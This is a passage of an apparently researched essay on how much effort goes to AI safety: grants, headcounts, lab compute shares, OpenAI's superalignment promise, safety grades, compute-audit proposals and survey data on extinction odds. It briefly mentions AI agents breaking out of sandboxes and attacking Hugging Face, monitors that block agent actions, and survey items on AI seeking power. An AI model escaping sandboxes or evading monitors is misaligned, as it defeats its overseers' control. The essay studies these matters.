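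In the discussion of the post, McAleese gave rough headcounts, found with ChatGPT, for other technical projects: about 2,000 researchers for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, 3,000 for the Human Genome Project and 400,000 workers for the Apollo programme. McAleese concluded that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. That's encouraging, but alignment researchers don't have an agreed test for having finished, whereas the genome researchers knew what a finished genome would look like.

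### Grants

Outside the labs' own budgets, most of the money for safety research comes from a few donors. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that all spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. Hazell (2026) wrote in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that by March 2026 grantmakers were directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year and would soon direct more than $1 billion. So spending on AI safety has grown at least twentyfold in nine years, much faster than the number of people working on it, by any count.

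The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Of the conference papers, 120 acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy and ten from the Long-Term Future Fund, the next philanthropic funder on the list. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical research on subjects ranging from deliberate attacks on models to "sophisticated misbehavior" by models.

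Coefficient also funds causes other than safety. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts its 2026 commitment to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends at $1 billion. That is probably more than all grantmakers worldwide were giving to AI safety when Hazell wrote. This could be evidence that even the main funder neglects safety, or that it sees more good projects in malaria.

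Three government bodies account for about an eighth of the people in McAleese's count. Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest single employer on the list, with 75 people, 50 of them technical. The British government gave the taskforce that became the institute an initial £100 million in 2023. McAleese puts the European Union's AI Office at 50 people and the American government's centre for AI standards at 10.

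The money looks large for the number of people. Suppose grants come to $500 million a year. Governments and frontier labs fund about 250 of McAleese's 1,100 people directly, which leaves 850, or nearly $600,000 in grants for each. Few of them earn close to that much. Some of the difference pays for computing power, office space and stipends for fellows. Some is probably due to people McAleese missed or who joined the field after the count. Some of the money also pays for things other than research. Tani (2026), for example, reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the safety movement is spending $10 million on coverage of AI.

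### A map of nearly $3 billion

Critics of the safety movement report the largest funding totals. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture, traces money from a small circle of donors to hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk. Fortune (2025) reported that Weiss-Blatt's total had passed $1 billion and that the donors included Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. By October 2026 the total on Weiss-Blatt's map of this funding had reached $2.879 billion.

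This is a different quantity from Hazell's hundreds of millions a year. The earlier figure, at least, adds up what the donors had given over time. The total also mixes research with advocacy, because Weiss-Blatt is mapping a network of think tanks and non-profits, many of which campaign for strict regulation or a moratorium. Such a map would include both a grant to study the inside of a language model and a grant to lobby for banning it, which makes sense for showing who funds a political movement. But $2.879 billion is not the amount spent on making AI safe, and comparing it with the labs' yearly budgets would be misleading.

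In 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used Weiss-Blatt's work to argue that the public's distrust of AI is manufactured. The funding is real, and it has surely helped some arguments reach more people. But people can also distrust AI because of their jobs or electricity bills, and a campaign's budget doesn't affect whether its claims are true.

### The new AI fortunes

Money from the AI companies themselves could soon far exceed all of this. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake that *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values at about $130 billion. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. Its seven co-founders also say they will give away 80% of their equity, KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported after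 Anthropic's record stock-market listing in November.

Anthropic's employees may also be important donors. The company had a programme that matched early staff's donations three to one, so someone who gave $1 million in shares directed $4 million to charity. The company says about half of its employees take part in donation matching.

Very little of this is firmly tied to safety research. Anthropic says that its own safety and interpretability work will continue inside the company, and that the new fund is for other kinds of giving, such as helping with AI's effects on jobs. Many of the co-founders and early staff care about AI risk, so their personal gifts are a likelier source of safety grants than the fund.

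Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would bring in $400 million a year, roughly what the whole field's grantmakers seem to have been directing in early 2026. Berger's projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares, and only Anthropic had done so by late November.

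Smaller companies give services rather than money. Thinking Machines Lab offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its service, to study the safety of models that anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The credits help academics who can't afford the computing power. They also bring the company users, and probably cost it less than their face value.

Some people in the safety movement would rather not depend on wealth from the AI labs. They worry that donors who got rich from Anthropic will favour its view that alignment is solvable and that building better models helps to solve it, and will give less to people who want to stop building them. This could happen even if the grants came with no conditions, because a donor who believes in a company's strategy will find projects that fit it more convincing.

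### Whether money is still the limit

Hazell thinks only 30 to 60 grantmakers in the world decide where this money goes. If 50 grantmakers direct $500 million a year, each has to place $10 million. If the total doubles and nobody new joins, each has to place $20 million, and the easiest way to do that is to write larger cheques to organisations they already know. 80,000 Hours warns in its career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* that much of the new money might take years to spend for this reason. 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving and is using the guide to recruit grantmakers, but it has no obvious motive to exaggerate how hard it is to give money away.

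Good projects may be scarce as well. Before the recent surge, Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the programme had been too limited by staff capacity. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised to find few excellent projects ready to start. In 2026 the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, was advertising for people to found new projects. Its *Project Tailwind* tells potential founders that there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

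Individual researchers can still find it hard to get funding. Even a funder with more money than good proposals may turn down a competent newcomer with no track record, because checking the newcomer's plan takes a grantmaker's time. The field seems to be moving from a shortage of money to a shortage of experienced people to judge and run projects. Rich donors can help with this second shortage, for instance by paying for training, but that takes longer than filling a funding gap.

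The new money could also disappear. Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the labs increasingly depends on how much investors think the labs are worth. More money is available for this work when the companies do well, so a collapse in their share prices would also hurt the groups that scrutinize them.

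*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) includes a list of questions that Chen wrote in October for a meeting on safety strategy. The first is how likely the leading labs are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter got an answer of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. If all safety funding moves with the labs' value, a 10% chance of an 80% fall reduces expected funding by only 8%. But if the fall came, an organisation that had hired staff because it expected gifts would have to lay most of them off.

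Another commenter thought this might not matter much, because a crash would probably mean that AI had slowed down, making safety money less urgent. That's reasonable if the crash comes from disappointing technology, but Chen points out that it could also come from the government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival, which would remove the money without reducing the danger. Safety organisations could protect themselves by saving more of their current funding, but those who think the next two years will decide the outcome have little reason to save.

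## How much the frontier labs devote to safety

Counts of papers, specialist staff and grants leave out most of what the frontier labs themselves spend on safety. The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that safety research used about 6% of its R&D compute, the computing power it uses for research and development rather than for serving customers.

### What the 6% covers

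Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things for the public to track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee a lab's AI agents, and how the lab divides its compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

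IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic's strict definition of safety research left out work that makes models both safer and more capable. Anthropic also left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which check for misuse, and therefore calls the estimate conservative.

This makes the 6% hard to compare with the third of R&D budgets that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked for, because their third included a good deal of work that also improves the product. Anthropic would have to devote another 27% of its R&D compute to such work to reach a third.

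The estimate also covers only one week, 13 to 20 July, and a single large training run could change the share a good deal. If safety research uses 6 units of compute a week, other experiments use 54, and a training run uses 40, safety's share is 6%. Without the training run, it would be 10%, even though the safety researchers did the same work.

Compute may also understate safety work because, as Anthropic itself says, safety research usually needs less of it than training a frontier model does. If a lab had 1,000 researchers, 200 of them working on safety, and each of the others used four times as much compute as each safety researcher, safety would have 20% of the staff and just under 6% of the compute. Anthropic's real staffing may be nothing like this, but a lab can devote a small share of its compute to safety and a much larger share of its staff.

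That defence gets weaker as AI does more of the research. According to IT之家, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. When AI agents do the research, a lab can add researchers by adding chips. A safety team that once needed mainly clever people could then use far more compute, so a low share of compute would be better evidence that the lab was holding the team back.

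Accounts conflict on what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for R&D done by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all R&D compute. If IT之家's fuller account is right, safety's share of compute is twice as large in AI-driven R&D as in R&D overall.

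Some of Anthropic's safety effort goes into monitoring rather than research. The company analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and found that a system that checks actions beforehand had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and a largely automated process selects about 50 of those for a person to review.

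### What 6% might come to in dollars

Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026. The result depends heavily on how much of that went on R&D, so the table below shows it for three assumed shares. The table is also based on the assumptions that the July week was typical and that an hour of computing costs the same whatever the lab uses it for.

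| Assumed R&D share of spending | R&D compute in the quarter | 6% for safety | At that rate for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | $3.3 billion | $200 million | $0.8 billion |
| One half | $5 billion | $300 million | $1.2 billion |
| Two thirds | $6.7 billion | $400 million | $1.6 billion |

Even the lowest of these figures is large for a field used to relying on grants. Excluding salaries, Anthropic alone may well spend more on chips for safety research than all the world's AI safety grantmakers were giving in early 2026. But on the same assumptions, it spends between $3.1 billion and $6.3 billion a quarter on chips for the rest of its R&D.

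Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year. If safety research keeps a constant 6% of that spending, its compute budget also quadruples each year, much faster than the number of safety researchers is growing. A bigger budget makes fixed problems easier, such as finding out how a particular model stores facts, but problems that grow with the models, such as checking whether each new one is hiding something, may need a constant or even rising share of compute.

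### What the labs publish

A lab's publications are easier to count than its chips. In January 2026, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index for *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026). Finke had a language model estimate, from the titles alone, how likely each publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, and then fitted a curve to each company's share of safety publications over time.

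The results were roughly the reverse of the companies' reputations. OpenAI's share was rising, Google DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly, and Anthropic's was clearly falling. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023. But the samples are small, and even the 90% confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly do.

When a version of Finke's analysis was posted for discussion, readers found more serious problems. The count missed posts that appear only on Anthropic's alignment blog, so it understated the company's safety work. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with language models, which lowers safety's share of its papers. Frontier labs rarely publish the research that improves their best models, because competitors would use it.

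This secrecy can make the published share almost meaningless. A lab with 100 research projects, 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities, might publish eight of the safety projects and 12 of the others. Safety would then make up 40% of its publications but 10% of its research. If the lab also began writing about its products, and the next year published eight safety pieces and 32 others, safety's share of publications would fall to 20% even if the research hadn't changed. Finke suggested that something like this might explain the decline in safety's share of Anthropic's publications, since the people behind products such as its programming agent had become more vocal.

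The count can also understate safety research. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind told Finke that they found it harder than others did to get resources or permission to publish, and the count would miss any work they couldn't publish. Finke had expected labs to release their successful capabilities research after about six months. A commenter replied that labs mostly don't release it for frontier models, so only private data could answer the question.

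One commenter thought it hardly mattered how much the labs devote to safety, because none of them was doing safety work that could prevent extinction. The commenter argued that the world would be slightly safer if the labs had no safety teams, since it would be easier to persuade governments to shut the labs down. This is an extreme version of the argument that time matters more than research, and it assumes the teams achieve almost nothing. Still, an increase in the share of resources devoted to safety would please only people who think the research is useful.

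### OpenAI's promise of 20%

When OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023, it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got anything close to that (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024).

The promise was vaguely worded. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year. If its total compute grew that fast, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be under 7% of the total a year later and a little over 2% after two years. A reader who took the announcement to mean a fifth of OpenAI's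 effort was therefore expecting far more than OpenAI had promised.

Even so, the team apparently got less compute than it could reasonably have expected from the promise. OpenAI set its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. Kahn's sources said the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests, even though the team's total never came near the promised level. In December 2023 the team published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026, gives the team's share of compute as around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

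Under the most generous reading of the promise, OpenAI could provide 1% or 2% in the first year and leave most of the compute for the fourth. But OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, several because they feared losing shares in the company, and OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Their account is still fairly credible, because Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said part of it publicly. He wrote on resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Most said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Sutskever was the only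 person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, so a public promise seems to have had little effect without a powerful person inside the company to insist on it.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company had to "keep elevating" its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. On this account, OpenAI had changed its mind about which safety research was useful rather than simply given up on it. People can hold that view sincerely, as LeCun does when he compares AI to jet engines. But OpenAI had created the superalignment team because it thought methods for controlling present models might fail on smarter ones, and testing present models does little to address that worry.

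Disbanding a team doesn't necessarily end its work. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of the superalignment team that it would move them elsewhere in the company, and Goldman (2024) reports that the team's work would become part of wider research. If all of them had continued the same projects, a count of safety researchers wouldn't have changed. But they would have lost their own budget, and it would have become harder to tell whether OpenAI had kept its promise of compute, because a promise to "safety" in general is much easier to meet than one to a named team.

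The end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and the later dispute over its Preparedness team raise the same difficulty. Tech Brew reports that when the *New Yorker* asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." The answer may reflect the representative more than the research, since OpenAI employs people who work on alignment, but it suggests that existential safety wasn't a familiar category in that part of the company.

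### Grades for the labs

Figures for the share of compute devoted to safety would be more useful if every lab measured it the same way. Anthropic describes its measurements as a prototype and says comparing labs would require a common method and independent checks. For now, the broadest comparison of the companies covers their safety practices instead.

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, in July. An independent panel of experts on technology and governance graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, technical research and governance. No company scored higher than a C+.

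| Company | Overall result, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Fourth, up from sixth |
| xAI | F; seventh, down from fourth |
| DeepSeek | F |
| Mistral | F; last |

The other two companies were Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, both Chinese. The failing companies came from America, China and Europe. Mistral, a European company, came last, although the European Union is a leader in regulating AI safety. OpenAI came first in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more kinds of outside testers than the others.

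These grades don't measure how much a company spends on safety. A lab could improve its grade cheaply by publishing a better policy, or spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research and still lose marks for weak governance. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades also don't certify that a company's models are safe to use. The panel can grade only on the information available to it. For the previous edition, in December 2025, it relied on public material and on survey answers from only five of the eight companies, according to Fortune (2025). A secretive company with good practices might therefore get a lower grade than it deserves.

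In its summary of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute says it intends the grades to create "reputational pressure" on companies that might otherwise put profit first. That aim gives the Institute some reason to grade strictly, but it doesn't explain why some companies score higher than others.

The December edition's lowest grades were for existential safety, where every company got a D or an F. Max Tegmark, the physicist who runs the Institute, said many of the companies were openly pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely. Hubinger has said much the same of Anthropic, where he leads alignment science.

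### What the labs give up

A company can also show that it takes safety seriously by giving something up for it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the July reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. These promises require nothing of a company until a dangerous model appears, and then keeping them could mean losing its lead. It's a bad sign that the labs retreated from them as their models became more powerful, because that is when the promises would start to constrain them.

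*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an unusually direct argument from October that began over a leaked draft of an AI bill Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the company's responses about the bill and listed nine things he saw as inconsistent with its talk of slowing down. They included using massive amounts of compute to speed up AI research, deals for $500 billion of compute, and a new version of its safety policy that abandoned the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable.

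In a long reply, Dario Amodei defended the change of policy as necessary flexibility, conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better, and said the spending on compute was ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. He also gave his own list of things that had cost the company money: supporting California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, when regulation was unpopular; delaying a powerful model; refusing to sell to companies based in China; and putting strong safeguards against biological weapons on its models.

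Mowshowitz accepts that these steps were costly and doesn't think any of them was a cynical scheme. None of them would be counted in a 6% share of R&D compute, though a delayed release can easily cost more than a research team. But Calvin's list is about a different matter, since a company can make real sacrifices to prevent the misuse of its present models while putting most of its research effort into building stronger ones. Amodei's reply is much better on preventing misuse than on where the research effort goes. He defends the latter by saying that Anthropic can influence other companies only if it stays at the frontier. Anyone who doubts that will think the other 94% of its R&D compute is going to a strategy that may not work.

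### Measuring compute by purpose

Anthropic published its own estimate for a week it chose, using categories it defined. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system that would let outsiders check such figures for any company. Dean and Larsen both work with the AI Futures Project. Their main aim in proposing the system is to slow capabilities research, but its records would also show fairly well how much a company devotes to safety.

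The company would first log every job that runs on its chips. An entry for an R&D job would list its owner, the type and number of chips, the time it ran, the code and data it used, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. An entry for a customer's request would also record which model answered and whether the company later used the conversation for training. Without that last item, the company could generate training data while appearing only to serve customers.

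The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, since a new chip does far more computation per hour than an old one. Otherwise, a lab could make safety's share look larger than it was by giving safety researchers its oldest chips.

AI systems and people would then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it helps capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. Training a stronger model counts, as do filtering its data and running the AI agents that plan its experiments. R&D that does almost nothing for capabilities goes into a separate category, as do safeguard classifiers, work for customers and idle chips. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably count as capabilities work, whatever its intent.

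Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would much rather label harmless work as capabilities than miss real capabilities work, because companies will redescribe whatever they can to get round a limit. They reject the safest definition, which would count everything a lab does, because companies should be free to use their remaining compute on safety, and because serving customers spreads the benefits of AI and knowledge of what it can do. They also ignore jobs that need very little compute, which makes the rule simpler but means it can't measure work that consists mostly of thinking.

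Such a definition works well for slowing AI down, but it gives only a lower bound on the amount of safety research. Combined with a limit on capabilities research, it could also discourage some useful work. A method that made models more honest and slightly more capable would count against the limit, so a lab might prefer a less effective method that counted as pure safety.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the system with made-up figures for a lab before and after a large cut in capabilities work.

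| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| R&D with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the first column, work with little effect on capabilities takes 4 of the 68 points that go to R&D, or just under 6%, which happens to match Anthropic's estimate. In the second it takes 11 of 30, or 37%, more than Bengio and Hinton's third, but the compute for that work has less than tripled. Most of the change in its share comes from cutting capabilities research, and most of the compute freed by those cuts goes to customers. A lab can therefore meet a target set as a share of R&D largely by cutting its other R&D. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models whether customers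 or capabilities research should give up compute for safety.

In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

The company would publish its figures about every two weeks, with an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear where false statements carry a penalty, such as in the safety framework that SB 53 requires and, later, in the company's financial reports. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI down needs such audits, even one without rules on compute. For instance, a lab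 that had agreed not to use a new model for research could still do so on chips that nobody was monitoring.

Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, perhaps by renting chips elsewhere and leaving them out of the log, or by describing capabilities research as something else. They think auditors who took extra measures could hold the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. If that means 6% of a lab's total compute, an auditor could easily confirm a fall in capabilities work from 66% to 20%, but couldn't be sure that a lab reporting 4% for safety research was doing any.

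Another of their suggestions may be more useful for safety research. Each report would describe about 30 projects from the category with little effect on capabilities, chosen at random with the odds weighted by compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category actually went to disguised capabilities work, there would be about a 96% chance that the 30 included at least one such project, though someone would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

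## What researchers say about the odds of disaster and the priority of safety

The best evidence of what AI researchers in general think about the danger comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the latest round with published results, 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, and the median respondent put the chance of an outcome like human extinction at about 5%.

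Those answers date from October 2023, although the paper by Grace and colleagues appeared in a journal only in October 2025. In July 2025, Grace wrote in a forum reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the 2024 results "should be out soon". Grace promised them "soon" again that October in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, but they don't appear to have come out since. The published series therefore ends well before AI agents began breaking out of their sandboxes, and opinion may have changed a good deal. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

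### How the survey works

Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first round of the survey with three academic collaborators (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). The resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), was mostly about when AI would reach various abilities. Most of the questions have stayed the same since, so the survey can show how opinion changes over time.

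In 2022 AI Impacts sent a survey to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and got 738 responses, a rate of 17%. In 2023 it tried to reach everyone who had published at any of six leading venues in 2022. Of the 18,459 people for whom it had working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

The 2023 respondents could claim $50, or direct it to charity, for a survey that took about 16 minutes. AI Impacts had first offered payment to only one of two groups of 1,003 researchers. That group responded much more often, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone.

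Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey short. Where wording might matter, Grace and colleagues gave different versions to different random groups, which let them measure its effect. As a result, most figures come from a few hundred to about 1,300 people, not from all 2,778. These samples are still large enough for most purposes. With 1,329 answers, as on the priority of safety research, chance alone would rarely shift a figure of 70% by more than 2.5 percentage points.

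### More priority for safety

Researchers were asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, meaning work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, compared with now.

In 2023, 34% of respondents answered "much more", 36% "more", 22% "about the same" and only 8% "less" or "much less". The share answering "more" or "much more" was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Only 167 people answered this question in 2016, but the rise from 2016 to 2022 is much too large to be due to chance. The further rise to 70% could easily be due to chance.

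Researchers wanted more safety research even though the field was already growing during those years. It has grown much faster since, and safety's share of papers at the top conferences rose more than fivefold between 2023 and 2026. By that measure, the increase would satisfy a respondent who wanted twice as much safety research in 2023, but not one who wanted ten times as much. Respondents didn't say how much more they wanted, so the 70% is a poor guide to whether they would consider today's effort sufficient.

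Respondents were also endorsing safety research in a broad sense. Everyone saw four examples of it, including research on long-term existential risks, and half of the 2023 respondents saw a fifth, about finding and reducing bias in AI models. Adding the fifth example made no detectable difference to the answers, which is mild evidence that enthusiasm for work on bias wasn't driving the result. Still, someone who wanted much more work on bias and none on extinction could honestly have answered "much more".

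### The odds of disaster

Grace and colleagues asked nearly all respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist one day. They defined HLMI as machines that, without help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

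On average, respondents gave a 52% chance to the two good outcomes, 21% to the neutral one and 27% to the two bad ones, including 9% to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. About 68% of respondents thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

Respondents also received one of three questions directly about extinction. The table compares their answers with those about an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. The figures come from Grace and colleagues and from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

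| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| HLMI is extremely bad for humanity in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

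Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, because the first is one case of the second. Yet the group asked about the narrower possibility gave the highest estimates, perhaps because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

Answers to the two questions differed less than the medians of 10% and 5% suggest. For the loss of control, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, compared with 47% for extinction by any route. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more.

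The means are two to four times the medians on the extinction questions because a minority gave very high odds. If nine people say 5% and a tenth says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. A reader who can't tell which respondents are right has some reason to use the mean, which gives the tenth person's view equal weight, but one who thinks the highest answers come from overconfident people will prefer the median. News reports that quote the 5% median give the lower of two defensible figures.

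| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |

In 2022, researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2060. In 2023, that year moved up to 2047, yet the mean chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell. The 2023 survey covered a wider range of venues, but this probably doesn't explain the fall, because researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML answered much like everyone else that year. Only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, compared with 95% in 2023, which could explain part of the fall if less worried respondents were more likely to quit.

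Respondents gave only moderate or low odds to some steps in the argument for alarm. The median respondent saw about an even chance that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years. The median chance given to AI becoming vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI was only 10%. Grace and colleagues also listed 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043. The median respondent thought only one was less likely than not, that the systems would "take actions to attain power", the trait a takeover most depends on.

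Researchers worried more about other scenarios than about an AI pursuing the wrong goals. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses and rulers using AI to control their people were both at 73%, and worsening inequality was at 71%. A scenario could rank highly because it seemed likely or because it seemed terrible, so the ranking doesn't contradict the odds they gave for extinction.

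### Important, but no more valuable to work on

Some respondents read Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem. It compares a very capable AI to a genie that takes wishes too literally and gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

Of those who judged the problem's importance, 41% called it very important and another 13% put it among the most important in the field, for a total of 54%. Only 14% said it was unimportant or not a real problem. A majority, 57%, thought it harder than other problems in AI. But when asked how valuable it was to work on today, 31% said more valuable than other problems, 39% said about the same and 30% said less.

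These answers can be consistent with the 70% who wanted more safety research, because a problem can be no more valuable than the average one and still get too little attention. If AI had 50 equally valuable problems, for example, each would deserve 2% of the effort, and one that got 0.5% would be neglected. This reading supports more alignment research, but not nearly as much as the third of R&D budgets that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked for.

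The answers are harder to reconcile with the odds researchers give for disaster. A 5% chance of everyone dying amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Someone who believed in odds like that would need a good reason to rate alignment the same as, say, making image recognition more accurate. They might think the work is premature or unlikely to succeed, or they might never have compared the two beliefs. The survey didn't ask for reasons, and totals for the whole group can't show how many individuals hold both views. But this is the best sign in ESPAI that researchers give the risk less weight than their own estimates warrant.

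Many respondents also thought other people's fears were misplaced. Of the 671 whom Grace and colleagues asked, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" (44%) or "almost entirely" (11%), down slightly from 59% in 2022.

The question was about "people's concerns", so respondents may have had the general public in mind rather than Russell or Hinton. A researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending badly and that most worried people got their ideas from films. The answer is somewhat condescending towards worried people, perhaps fairly in part, but it doesn't show that researchers are unworried themselves.

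Most of the researchers surveyed in 2023 didn't want to slow down either. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster. The question covered only changes that would affect all projects equally, so we can't tell from the answers how many wanted to slow only the most powerful systems.

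### Objections to the questions and the people asking them

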